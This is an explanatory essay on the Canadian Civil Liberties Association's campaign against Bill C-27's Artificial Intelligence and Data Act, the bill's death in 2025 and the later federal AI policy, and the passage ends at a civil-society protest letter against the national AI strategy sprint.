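# The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's response to the death of Bill C-27 and its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

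## Bill C-27 and CCLA's objections to it, 2022 to 2024

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) is an independent national organisation that has defended civil liberties and human rights since 1964 through research, advocacy and litigation. From 2023 it campaigned against the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have been Canada's first AI statute.

AIDA was one part of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, which François-Philippe Champagne, then minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. It was an omnibus bill, which combines several distinct reforms. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) describes its three acts. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents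 Act (PIPEDA), the federal private-sector law of 2000. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a tribunal to rule on penalties under the CPPA. The government had already tried to pass those two acts as Bill C-11, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021, but the third act, AIDA, was new.

The Parliament of Canada's official record, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), shows that the House approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023 and that its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee) began studying it on 26 September. The bill was still in committee when it died at the end of the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025.

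### How AIDA would have worked

AIDA covered anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran an AI system in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It did not cover federal government institutions. Section 3 also exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment (the signals intelligence agency). Cabinet could add other federal or provincial bodies to the exemption by regulation.

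Nearly all the duties depended on whether a system was a "high-impact system". A firm first had to assess whether its own system met the criteria (section 7). If it did, the firm had to set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of "harm" or "biased output" (section 8) and monitor whether those measures worked (section 9). It also had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system on a website, and tell the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause "material harm" (sections 10 to 12). A firm whose system was not high-impact had to do little more than record its reasons for thinking so and, if it handled anonymised data, put some safeguards in place.

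The minister of industry would enforce these rules unless cabinet chose someone else, according to *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, a clause-by-clause text compiled by three lawyers, Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023). The minister could demand records, order an audit at the firm's expense and require the firm to fix any problems found. The minister could also order a firm to stop using a high-impact system that seemed to pose a serious risk of imminent harm. An AI and Data Commissioner could take over most of these powers, but the commissioner would be an official in the minister's own department, and the minister did not have to appoint one. A company that breached its duties would face a fine of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. Graver offences, such as recklessly releasing a system that then caused serious injury, would carry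 higher fines and prison terms of up to five years less a day.

AIDA left much of its content to later cabinet regulations. These would set the criteria for a high-impact system, define "material harm", specify the grounds that could justify a biased output, and detail the measures firms had to take.

### What CCLA wanted changed

CCLA sent the industry committee its own brief on 12 September 2023, two weeks before the hearings began. The brief, *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27* (Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv, 2023), argued that the whole bill put commercial interests ahead of fundamental rights, and that Parliament had to amend AIDA heavily if it would not scrap it. It made 23 recommendations: nine on the CPPA, one on making the tribunal more independent, and thirteen on AIDA.

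On the CPPA, CCLA asked Parliament to recognise privacy as a fundamental human right in the preamble and in section 5, where the draft set the individual's right of privacy beside organisations' need for data. It wanted section 2 to define "sensitive" information, which the draft mentioned often without defining, and to list biometric data (faces, fingerprints, voice patterns) along with health, financial and similar data. It also wanted to remove several business exceptions to consent, mainly section 18(3), which let a firm use personal data without consent if the firm judged that its "legitimate interest" outweighed any adverse effect on the person. That objection was fair, although the draft required that a reasonable person would expect the use and that the firm put its assessment in writing. CCLA's objection to section 12 is weaker. It treated the section's list of factors as exemptions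 from consent, but Charland and colleagues describe the list as a test of necessity and proportionality, and it applied whether or not the firm needed consent. One factor CCLA wanted to delete was whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefits, and deleting it could have left people with less protection.

Konikoff and colleagues devoted most of their space to AIDA, beginning with its definition of harm. Section 5(1) recognised only physical or psychological injury, property damage and financial loss. The duty to reduce risk covered only harm and biased output, so firms could ignore whatever the definition left out. Konikoff and colleagues said it left out privacy, dignity and autonomy. They drew on the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that regulating by risk tends to devalue injuries that are hard to measure. Their amendment would have extended section 5(1) to "material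 or immaterial" harms, a phrase from the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. It would also have added privacy as a human right to AIDA's purpose clause, section 4. They somewhat overstated the absence of privacy from AIDA, since section 38 made it an offence to build or use an AI system with personal information that one knew or believed to come from a crime. But an ordinary failure to get consent would seldom have met that test.

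The same definition covered only harm to individuals. A face-matching tool that misidentifies members of one racial group more often than others does a small harm to each person and a larger one to the group, and CCLA thought the larger harm would be unduly difficult to prove through individual losses. It asked that section 5(1) cover harm to groups and that biased output count as a harm in itself.

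AIDA defined "biased output" as output that adversely differentiated "without justification" on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. The draft did not define justification, and section 36(a) let cabinet do so later. CCLA wanted to delete both the phrase and section 36(a), arguing that it is hard to conceive of anything that could justify a biased output. That argument is too broad, since human rights law accepts some good-faith reasons for treating people differently, for instance by age. But the amendment was more modest, because AIDA only required firms to look for the risk of biased output and reduce it, and did not prohibit such output. The amendment would have given firms more to look for and prevented cabinet from excusing whole kinds of bias in advance.

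The longest dispute was over the bill's failure to define a high-impact system. Konikoff and colleagues asked whether a system would qualify because it did the most harm, affected the most people, or was used by the most businesses, since the bill left this unclear. They wanted section 5(1) to define the category by a system's potential for material and immaterial harm. They also wanted other tiers based on the European model, including a class of unacceptable systems and lighter duties for systems of limited or low impact.

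Champagne's office had defended the gap in May 2023 as part of a "flexible framework" that could evolve with the technology. Many people in the field agreed. Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* (2023) reported that 75 AI researchers and startups had published an open letter in April 2023, days before the vote in principle, asking Parliament to pass AIDA within weeks. The signatories granted that one could argue for improvements, but they called the proposal "directionally sound" and thought that a framework filled in by regulations would be agile enough to cope with new capabilities. IVADO, a Montreal research consortium that signed the letter, added a commercial reason in *Support for C-27's Bill Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023), arguing that an early law would show businesses abroad that they could turn to Canada for trustworthy AI.

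This argument has some merit. Generative AI had taken off since Champagne tabled the bill, and CCLA complained that the bill might go out of date before it passed. But CCLA wanted Parliament to do the updating, through periodic review and annual reports, and wrote that as drafted there was "hardly any law to amend". Cabinet can rewrite a regulation with far less scrutiny than a statute gets, and legislators and outside groups have little chance to object.

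The government then made concessions. On 28 November 2023 Champagne sent the committee a full set of draft amendments, with a guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), or ISED, the department that drafted AIDA and also promotes the AI industry. A schedule to the act would now list seven classes of high-impact use: employment decisions, access to services, certain uses of biometrics, content moderation, health care, courts and policing. Cabinet could still change the list by regulation, but only after weighing specified factors, including human rights. The amendments showed that a definition in the statute was compatible with flexibility, as CCLA had said. In his covering letter, Champagne also argued against further delay, warning that AI systems would otherwise stay unregulated in Canada for many more years.

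CCLA's objections about oversight were less successful. Under section 7, each firm would have classified its own system, and firms had a reason to choose a lower classification because a higher one brought expensive duties. CCLA wanted an independent third party to make the assessment. It also objected that the minister who wrote the rules would enforce them, and its petition, launched in July 2023, added that the same minister was responsible for promoting AI innovation. CCLA's proposed amendment to sections 13 to 21 would have created an independent regulator or given the federal Privacy Commissioner a share of the oversight. The November text partly addressed these objections, though it kept the AI and Data Commissioner inside the minister's department. Austin and colleagues show that the commissioner would have gained audit powers and could have disagreed with a firm's classification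 of its own system.

The exemption for security agencies remained unchanged. CCLA asked Parliament to remove section 3(2), to widen the purpose clause in section 4 to cover public-sector AI, and to reword the rest of the act to match. Section 3(1), which excluded government institutions generally, would also have had to be removed, but the recommendations do not name it. CCLA cited a case in which facial recognition played a part in immigration officials' decision to revoke a Black woman's refugee status, and the federal police's use of privately acquired tools to search people's devices. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada replied that the Charter of Rights and a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions already bound government, and that AIDA would still apply to commercial systems sold to police, courts and hospitals. This partly answered the concern about policing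 but not about defence and intelligence, because section 3(2) exempted any product under those agencies' control, whoever had built it.

### A shopping-centre camera under the bill

Konikoff and colleagues cited Cadillac Fairview as an example of what unregulated AI leads to, saying the shopping-centre owner had collected 5 million photos of shoppers without consent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) gives a slightly different account. For two months in 2018, small cameras in the digital maps at 12 malls captured the face of anyone in view. Software converted each face into a string of numbers and estimated the person's age range and gender. The images were kept only briefly, but a supplier, Mappedin, kept about 5 million of the numerical representations on a disused server. The federal, Alberta and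 British Columbia commissioners found no evidence that anyone had used them to identify shoppers, but they did find that the company had not obtained the express opt-in consent it needed.

If AIDA had applied as drafted, it would probably have covered both the malls' owner and the system's supplier, because the malls were in five provinces. Each company would then have decided for itself whether the system was high-impact. Cadillac Fairview maintained throughout the investigation that its data were anonymous and that it collected no personal information, so it would have been very unlikely to choose the stricter category. It would have filed its reasons, taken some care over anonymisation, and kept using the system.

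Even if the system were classed as high-impact, little would change. The company would have to reduce the risk of harm, but no shopper was injured or lost money or property, and people who never noticed a camera could hardly show psychological harm. It would have to reduce the risk of biased output, but a wrong guess about someone's age disadvantages nobody unless the mall acts on it, for example by showing different offers to different shoppers. It would also have to post a description of the system on a website, which a shopper looking for a store would not read. The minister could have shut the system down only if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm, in the same narrow sense.

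CCLA's amendments would change the handling of the case from the first step. An outside assessor would classify the system, taking into account the potential for immaterial harm, including loss of privacy. The company's own risk measures would then have to cover covert face-scanning. The power to stop a system would extend to serious threats to privacy, and the Privacy Commissioner might share in the decision to use it. Shoppers would be told that the system is running and could opt out, but this is weaker than the opt-in consent that the commissioners had already demanded under PIPEDA. In this example, existing privacy law was the stronger tool for the individual shopper, while CCLA's version of AIDA would have added scrutiny of the system before and during its use.

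The government's November amendments might not have applied to the mall cameras. The biometric class covered identifying a person or assessing a person's behaviour or state of mind, and estimating age and gender is arguably neither.

The Right2YourFace Coalition, a group of organisations and scholars concerned with facial recognition, had raised a similar question as the committee took up the bill. CCLA signed the coalition's *Joint letter on Bill C-27's impact on oversight of facial recognition technology* with eight other organisations and 30 individuals. The signatories asked whether a grocery store's coupon system would count as high-impact, and whether recognising faces would change the answer. They wanted the bill itself to class all facial recognition as high-impact, which would have settled the mall case. CCLA's petition had gone further and asked for a moratorium on the technology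 in Canadian industry until proper rules existed.

### From amendment to withdrawal

That petition asked the government to revise AIDA and had over 6,500 signatures by the time of the September brief. The brief also focused on amendments, though it mentioned scrapping the act as a possibility. Thirteen days later, on 25 September 2023, the eve of the first hearing, CCLA joined 18 other organisations and 26 individuals in a stronger open letter to Champagne, published as OpenMedia's *Joint Letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023). The signatories wanted AIDA taken out of Bill C-27. They thought the act unfit for committee study and feared that it would use up the time the privacy provisions needed. They also insisted that a separate bill could still produce rules by 2025, ISED's target date.

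Several of the group's points match CCLA's own brief, but the complaint about process is more prominent. They wrote that ISED had held no public consultation before tabling AIDA, and that a department with a mandate to support the AI industry should not be the act's main author or sole regulator. They cited OECD guidance that giving one body both the supporting and regulating roles can make it worse at either and reduce public confidence in it. They also listed five areas that would need immediate work if the minister refused to separate the act. The demand for separation came from the group. In CCLA's press release, *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach*, Daniel Konikoff, who ran CCLA's privacy and technology programme, said only that AIDA was not fit to protect rights.

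Konikoff appeared before the industry committee on 2 November 2023. His opening statement, available on openparliament.ca, was milder than the letter. He commended the government for trying to modernise the law and asked for three changes: recognition of privacy as a human right in both the CPPA and AIDA, together with protection against algorithmic bias; an explicit definition of sensitive information that included biometrics; and fewer exceptions to consent. He turned to AIDA's future only at the end, saying it needed "fundamental rethinking" if Parliament was not going to scrap it, reset it or separate it from the bill. The petition had passed 8,000 signatures by then. He also said procedural hurdles made it difficult to discuss the bill's potential amendments. Champagne had described changes to AIDA on the first day of hearings, but the committee did not receive their full text until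 almost four weeks after Konikoff testified.

The next joint letter centred on that sequence. On 24 April 2024 CCLA and nearly 60 other signatories called on Champagne to withdraw AIDA from the bill, hold a full public consultation and only then reintroduce an improved version. The signatories were a broader group than before, including the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, and the Response Marketing Association, a business group, as well as civil liberties and labour organisations. According to their release, Just Peace Advocates' *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024), the promised rewrite had caught witnesses and committee members off guard, and some groups had to redo submissions they had already made. Champagne could cite the extensive feedback his officials had gathered since June 2022, and the amendments respond to some of it. But the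 government had fixed the basic design before gathering that feedback, and the signatories complained that nobody had asked the public about it.

They also compared the $5.1 million the government had just set aside for the AI and Data Commissioner, an eighth of what the Privacy Commissioner's office received, with the $2 billion it had set aside to stimulate the AI industry.

CCLA's own language had become harsher by then. Noa Mendelsohn Aviv, its executive director and a co-author of the September brief, called AIDA "a disaster for privacy and human rights" in the joint release, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (2024) repeated this judgment on its own website. Its demands had changed less than its tone. The signatories of both joint letters asked for AIDA to be removed from Bill C-27. Those who signed in September had promised that this need not delay regulation, whereas those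 who signed in April put consultation first and gave no date. Some of the April signatories still had a package of minimum amendments from March 2024 to fall back on if the government went ahead with the bill. The government did go ahead, and the committee held its last meeting on the bill on 26 September 2024.

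## Why the bill failed, in CCLA's account, January to May 2025

The industry committee had not studied Bill C-27 for more than three months when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign. Governor General Mary Simon agreed to prorogue Parliament until 24 March while the Liberal Party chose a new leader. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session, and according to the law firm Fasken (2025), it "entirely terminated" every bill that had not received royal assent, the final step in becoming law.

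The House can sometimes undo this. Members may revive a bill in the next session at the stage it had reached, either by unanimous consent or by passing a motion, according to the House's procedure manual, *The Parliamentary Cycle*. Bill C-27 could therefore have gone back to the committee in late March. But on 23 March, the day before Parliament was due to return, an election was called for 28 April (Wagner, 2025). An election ends the whole Parliament, so the next government would have to start again with a new bill. The Liberals won under Mark Carney, Trudeau's successor, and on 13 May Evan Solomon became minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation.

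PIPEDA, the old privacy law that the commissioners had applied to the mall cameras, stayed in force. It still covered companies that fed personal information into AI systems, but Canada had no statute on AI itself. DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) told businesses to expect no change to the federal privacy regime for the foreseeable future.

The committee was far from finishing. The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* lists 34 meetings on the bill, and at the last one members were still on clause 2, which contained the CPPA. In Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), the law firm Gowling WLG counts 69 witnesses but only 11 amendments considered. Brian Masse, the New Democratic Party (NDP) member on the committee, said over 240 had been proposed. The committee never reached AIDA, so it never voted on the changes that Champagne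 had proposed in November 2023.

### The joint letter and its diagnosis

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's online archive on the bill lists no statement from January 2025, and its earliest known response to the bill's death is a joint letter of 28 May 2025. The letter, *Overhaul Canada’s Digital Policy Approach*, appeared on the letterhead of OpenMedia, which campaigns for an open, affordable and surveillance-free internet. It was addressed to Carney, Solomon and the ministers of industry, justice and culture. Nine organisations and five individual experts signed it, including CCLA, its British Columbia counterpart, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group and Michael Geist of the University of Ottawa. The signatories were a much narrower group than those who had asked for AIDA's withdrawal in April 2024, and included no unions or business associations.

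The signatories first criticised how the last government had organised its digital policy. They listed five bills: C-11 on online streaming (not the 2020 privacy bill of the same number), C-18 on online news, C-26 on cybersecurity, C-27, and C-63 on online harms. They wrote that these had come from three ministries with too little coordination. They thought this had led to overlap, contradiction, missed issues, confusion about what the government wanted, and possibly extra costs for businesses.

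In its summary of the joint letter, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (2025) wrote that the reforms failed to get proper study and pass because digital policy was split between agencies with competing mandates. The letter itself mostly blames bundling, which fits the record better. C-11 and C-18 came out of the same uncoordinated arrangement, and both became law in 2023. The privacy and AI parts of Bill C-27 also came from a single department, ISED, so rivalry between ministries is a poor explanation for why that bill stalled.

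The signatories also blamed the way AIDA was developed. Like the earlier letters, they criticized the lack of public consultation, which they thought had deprived the government of useful feedback and left the committee with an incomplete text that kept changing. Documents that the researcher Blair Attard-Frost obtained under the Access to Information Act support the complaint about consultation. Future of Good's *New documents show how ‘civil society’ contributed to draft AI and privacy* reports that ISED planned to hold "extensive consultations" once AIDA had received royal assent.

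The confusion at committee can be traced to the late arrival of the government's amendments. On 28 September 2023, two days after Champagne had described his amendments without supplying their text, the committee gave him five business days to produce it, according to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills*. He sent further details on 4 October. After a second order from the committee, he supplied the wording of the privacy amendments on 20 October and that of the AIDA amendments on 28 November. By then the committee had held ten of its 21 meetings up to the end of witness testimony in February 2024, so many witnesses had commented on a version of AIDA that the minister intended to replace. The delay does not explain why the committee later got stuck on the privacy part of the bill, because it had had the government's wording for that part since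 October.

### What bundling was supposed to have done

Most of the letter is about omnibus bills. The signatories argued first that combining privacy and AI made the bill too complicated to study. They said members received so much advice on so many subjects that they found it nearly impossible to turn it into amendments, and outside groups could not participate fully. Gowling WLG's tally gives this some support. Harms from AI came up in 65 per cent of the committee's meetings, more than any other issue, including children's privacy (53 per cent) and the exceptions to consent (47 per cent), but the committee never got to amend the AI part of the bill.

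The CCLA also thought that bundling AIDA with privacy reform had weakened support for the bill. Many potential supporters liked parts of it but could not endorse the whole, which left it with few strong defenders in a minority Parliament, where the government needed votes from another party. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer who had worked to improve the bill at committee, was also ambivalent. In National Magazine's *Death on the order paper*, he had mixed feelings about the bill's death, but he called AIDA "half-baked" and hoped that a future government would not attach privacy reform to it again.

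The evidence from Parliament is weaker. In November 2022 the Speaker ruled that AIDA was different enough from the rest of the bill to need its own vote at second reading, when the House approves a bill in principle. Members could therefore have supported one part and rejected the other, but hardly any did. The two votes were 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. Splitting the bill would also not have won over every critic. CCLA had wanted nine changes to the CPPA, and the May 2025 signatories called the privacy reforms "long-overdue, but inadequate".

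Their argument is strongest on delay. In an omnibus bill, they wrote, no part can move forward without the rest. Rick Perkins, a Conservative on the committee, described a very similar problem on 21 November 2024. According to the House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 146* (2024), he said that Champagne had asked the opposition parties what it would take to get the bill through. They had told him, but he had not come back with the changes to the tribunal and the AI part that they "all required in order to proceed". So the dispute over AIDA was holding up the privacy clauses even though the committee was still far from reaching AIDA.

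The signatories' other example was Bill C-63. Its first part would have created an Online Harms Act, while its second and third parts would have amended the Criminal Code and the Canadian Human Rights Act to deal with hate speech. The signatories said that these far more controversial amendments had largely overshadowed the first part. The government had consulted at length on online harms beforehand, so a lack of consultation could not have been this bill's main problem. The government eventually came to share the signatories' view. The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead on the order paper as Parliament prorogued* (2025) notes that it announced in December 2024 that it would split the bill in two, too late to make any difference.

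But C-63 provides little evidence of how bundling affects committee study, because it was still at second reading when the session ended and had received only a brief preliminary study. Bill C-26 is a partial counterexample. It combined amendments to the Telecommunications Act with a new act on critical cyber systems, and it passed both the House and the Senate. It died at prorogation because the Senate had to correct a numbering error and the House had not yet approved the correction. A bill with two parts could evidently pass both chambers if the parts were closely related, which is consistent with the letter.

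### The dispute over the tribunal

The letter does not mention the tribunal, the issue that stalled the committee. Under the bill, the Privacy Commissioner could recommend a fine, but only the tribunal could impose one. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, moved to remove the tribunal from the CPPA. His amendment, recorded in the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for 26 September, would have let the commissioner impose fines directly after hearing from the company. The company could still have asked a court to review the decision.

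The usual argument for a tribunal is that whoever investigates a company should not also decide its punishment. According to Gowling WLG's (2025) later summary, the opposition parties worried that the tribunal would slow enforcement and weaken the commissioner. Masse feared that political appointees would overrule the commissioner. He said a similar tribunal had made the Competition Bureau pay $10 million towards Rogers's legal costs after the Bureau failed to block Rogers's takeover of Shaw, another telecoms company. CCLA had taken a milder position in 2023, asking for the tribunal to be made more independent, not abolished.

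Opposition members held six of the eleven votes normally cast on the committee, so the Liberals would lose if the other parties stayed together. The committee broke off its clause-by-clause review at the end of May 2024 and made no progress on the tribunal when it returned to the bill for three meetings in September. Perkins accused the Liberals of filibustering (talking to prevent a vote) in five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings held that spring. Ryan Turnbull, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, rejected the word and described the same meetings as vigorous debate and questions to officials, though he conceded that the committee had "reached an impasse" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*). Masse, who belonged to neither of the two main parties, agreed with Perkins that the government side had been delaying.

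The Liberals also blamed the opposition for delays. In April 2024 Turnbull accused the Conservatives of bringing a new motion every week to hold up the bill, according to openparliament.ca, and in September Champagne said publicly that the opposition had been slowing it for over a year. The complaint had some merit. Perkins moved motions on other subjects at the committee's last two meetings on the bill, one about a green-technology fund on 23 September and one about electric-vehicle factories on 26 September. Both sides used up time, but the Liberals had the stronger motive to delay a vote on the tribunal, because they would probably have lost it.

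A settlement briefly looked possible. On 23 September the committee agreed to set the bill aside for about four weeks and return to it on 21 October (House of Commons, *Minutes of Proceedings*, 2024). Turnbull hoped to negotiate during the break. The committee did not return to the bill in October, and a study of electronic payments that the House had ordered then filled its calendar until Christmas. By 21 November the opposition was still waiting for the government's new amendments, and Masse asked whether the government had "run up the white flag". The committee then voted six to five, against Turnbull's wishes, to put a two-meeting study of a loan to the satellite company Telesat ahead of Bill C-27 in the new year.

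OpenMedia's executive director, Matt Hatfield, told The Wire Report in January 2025 that Bill C-27 was the biggest mess the government had left, and he blamed partisan wrangling for bringing the committee to a standstill. The joint letter that his organisation issued four months later focuses instead on how to draft and study bills. The signatories may have avoided the politics out of tact, since they were trying to persuade a new Liberal government in which Champagne was now finance minister. But their account is less complete as a result, because wrangling over the tribunal could have stopped a privacy bill that had no AI act attached.

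The government had also lost a lot of time before committee hearings began. The House debated the bill on only six days in the ten months before its vote in principle, and hearings started five months after that vote. In The Hill Times' *Canada remains at the ‘wrong end of the data vacuum’*, Senator Colin Deacon, who followed the bill closely, blamed the government's "political indifference" as well as "bickering and gamesmanship" in committee.

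### Whether a separate privacy bill would have passed

Members of Parliament tried several times to separate privacy from AI. In June 2023, before hearings began, the Conservatives proposed splitting the bill into three, according to openparliament.ca. In May 2024, they proposed splitting it into two. On 10 December 2024, a week before the House was due to rise for the winter, Masse moved to let the committee divide it into a privacy bill and an AI bill. In his speech, he cited CCLA's concerns and the April 2024 joint letter, and added that the Canadian Chamber of Commerce also wanted the subjects separated (openparliament.ca, 2024). The Liberals opposed the split and defended a "holistic approach", according to the summary in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2024). That same month, the government agreed to split Bill C-63.

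Masse's motion would have kept the tribunal, the subject of the committee's main dispute, in the privacy bill. The Conservatives' proposal to split the bill three ways would have put the tribunal in its own bill, but the CPPA would still have needed rewriting because it relied on the tribunal to impose fines.

Deacon was confident that privacy reform would have succeeded with more political will and less bickering, but he was unsure about AIDA. In September 2024, Masse had similarly thought that the privacy part could still pass, but that the AI part probably didn't have enough time to get through the Senate, even if Parliament ran its full term.

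Deacon seems slightly overconfident, given the parliamentary calendar. In the autumn of 2024 the Conservatives tied up the House in a dispute over government documents, and few bills passed. To be reasonably safe, a privacy bill would have needed to leave the House by about June that year. Without AIDA, the hearings might have been shorter, and the clause-by-clause review might have started around the new year, three months earlier than it did. If the committee had then taken the same ten meetings to reach deadlock, the parties would have had the spring to settle the tribunal question. A new privacy law could plausibly have passed this way, but only with a compromise that the government failed to produce in the seven months after the review broke off.

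Trudeau's resignation probably did the bill little harm by comparison. If he had stayed, the committee could have returned to it in February at the earliest, with the opposition parties threatening to bring down the government. In *Digital laws in limbo*, written for OpenMedia while Parliament was prorogued, Fung (2025) thought the bill would have the best chance if privacy were separated from AI and the government accepted stronger privacy provisions. By the end of 2024, the Liberals had not agreed to split the bill or remove the tribunal.

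## What CCLA asked of the new government, May 2025 to early 2026

CCLA and 13 other signatories ended their joint letter of 28 May 2025 with five recommendations. All five concern how to legislate, and none mentions AI by name. Readers still have to go back to CCLA's 2023 brief to find out what it thinks an AI law should contain.

OpenMedia and the other signatories wanted one department to set out and coordinate digital policy, with authority to call on the rest of government for help. Three ministries had produced the last government's bills, so Carney would have had to move responsibilities from at least two of them. The signatories did not name a department, but they saw Solomon's appointment as a chance to start a "whole-of-government process".

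CCLA also wanted a separate bill for each clearly defined issue. Privacy, online safety and AI would then each need their own debates and votes, which would take more of the House's time.

Adequate committee time is harder for a government to promise, because committees set their own agendas and the Liberals had again won only a minority. A government can still supply its amendments before the witnesses appear and let the committee vote even when it expects to lose, neither of which the Liberals had done with Bill C-27.

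The fourth recommendation was to hold an open public consultation, with a broad cross-section of Canadians, on any priority issue that had not yet had one. In practice this mainly meant AI, since the government had already consulted at length on online harms. The last recommendation was to begin with overdue reforms that had broad support, such as stronger online privacy and action on the most easily identifiable illegal content. In OpenMedia's *Civil society calls for overhaul of Canada’s approach to digital policy* (2025), Matt Hatfield asked the government to work with every party on these reforms.

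Together, these final two requests put an AI law last, whereas the signatories of September 2023 had still hoped for AI rules by 2025. The letter also makes the consensus on privacy look firmer than it was. Every party wanted a stronger privacy law, but they had been deadlocked for months over who should impose the fines.

### Two tensions in the requests

In 2023, CCLA had objected to a bill that let the industry minister both promote and regulate AI. Now it wanted a single department to run digital policy, and the obvious candidate was ISED, where Solomon had his office.

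This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because coordinating legislation and enforcing it are different jobs. A coordinating department decides which bills come first, checks that their definitions are consistent and stops two ministries from regulating the same thing, while an enforcer investigates companies and orders them to change what they do. PIPEDA already separates these jobs by making the industry minister responsible for the act and having the Privacy Commissioner investigate complaints. CCLA's 2023 brief proposed a similar separation for AI.

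But separating them answers only half of the objection. The September 2023 signatories had also said that ISED should not be the main author of an AI law, and a coordinating department would have a large say in the drafting. An independent regulator can enforce only what Parliament has passed, and even with one, AIDA's definition of harm would not have covered the shopping-centre cameras. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, which also signed the May 2025 letter, later recommended both an independent regulator and consultations led by someone other than the AI minister or the industry ministry (ICLMG, 2026). The May letter would allow for this if the coordinating job went to a department with no mandate to promote the industry, such as Justice.

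The signatories' preference for narrow bills is harder to reconcile with CCLA's wish for AI rules that bind companies, government departments and security agencies. In principle, though, a bill on a narrow subject can cover all three. One AI act could apply the same definition of harm to a bank, an immigration office and an intelligence service.

The signatories' own argument about delay counts against a single bill. Rules for intelligence agencies would involve the ministers of defence and public safety, and a dispute over those rules could delay the rules for hiring software. Separate bills would avoid that problem, but the government would have little reason to hurry with the one that limited its own powers. Two bills would be the safer choice for CCLA only if the government tabled them together.

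### Solomon's approach to regulation

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, two weeks after the letter. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and try to make sure its economy benefited from AI. According to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025), he would focus regulation on privacy and data protection, and any further rules would come in steps. He thought it a waste of time for Canada to regulate alone when the United States and China did not want to accept constraints. He said Bill C-27 was "not gone", but the government would have to re-examine it.

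AI minister Evan Solomon sounded dismissive about consultation. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* quotes him as refusing to "go into a little black box", consult 5,000 people and come out with a purely Canadian solution. BetaKit also reported that, according to a count by Andrew Clement, who signed the May letter, the Trudeau government had consulted 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups on Bill C-27.

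Within two weeks, Solomon made a promise much closer to what the signatories wanted. The Logic (2025) reported on 23 June that he would not bring AIDA back in full, was considering which parts to revive, and would consult on any new AI rules before introducing them.

By the autumn Solomon was promising legislation, though he described it as "light, tight, right" (BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws*). He told a Montreal conference on 24 September that the government would address concerns about AI through privacy reform, with protections for children and against deepfakes (The Canadian Press' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025)). A month later, Karadeglija (2025) reported that he still rejected wide-ranging AI regulation but might add age restrictions for chatbots and a right to delete deepfakes to the privacy bill.

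Solomon's plan followed the letter's recommendation to start with privacy. Adding chatbots to the privacy bill mixed subjects again, though far less than Bill C-27 had. The plan differed more from CCLA's own position, because it excluded a general AI law, let alone one that covered security agencies.

### The national sprint

At the Montreal conference, Solomon also promised a new national AI strategy by the end of the year, almost two years ahead of schedule. To prepare it, ISED ran a "national sprint" from 1 to 31 October 2025, with a public questionnaire and an expert task force.

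The questionnaire had 26 questions under eight headings. Only three came under safety and public trust, according to The Canadian Press in meadowlakeNOW's *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026). One of these asked what regulations Canada needed. Most of the other questions were about research, adoption, investment and infrastructure, and some took the aim for granted, such as "What supports would make our champions own the podium?"

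ISED's *AI Strategy Taskforce* lists 28 members. At least eleven worked for companies or an investment firm, and seven were academics, mostly in computing, engineering, business or medicine. None came from a civil liberties or human rights organisation. Four members covered the theme of safety and public trust, including the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models.

Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, thought the task force's membership showed that the government already had a strategy and wanted help making it explicit. In *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, she also objected to the instruction that members consult "their networks", which sounded to her like insider networking. She was wrong that the group had nobody with expertise in labour issues, since it included a researcher from the Canadian Union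 of Public Employees. But her broader point that the task force was weighted towards industry stands, and the economist Joel Blit, who supported the exercise, agreed with it. He told The Canadian Press that he liked the urgency because Canada was falling behind, but that industry was too heavily represented (CKOM).

### The protest letter

Groups and individuals who had worked on AIDA began collecting signatures for a letter against the sprint in its last full week. On 24 October, Mckelvey (2025), in *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI*, asked colleagues to sign the letter and pass it on to organisations new to the subject. The letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), was addressed to Solomon, the industry minister Mélanie Joly and the task force.

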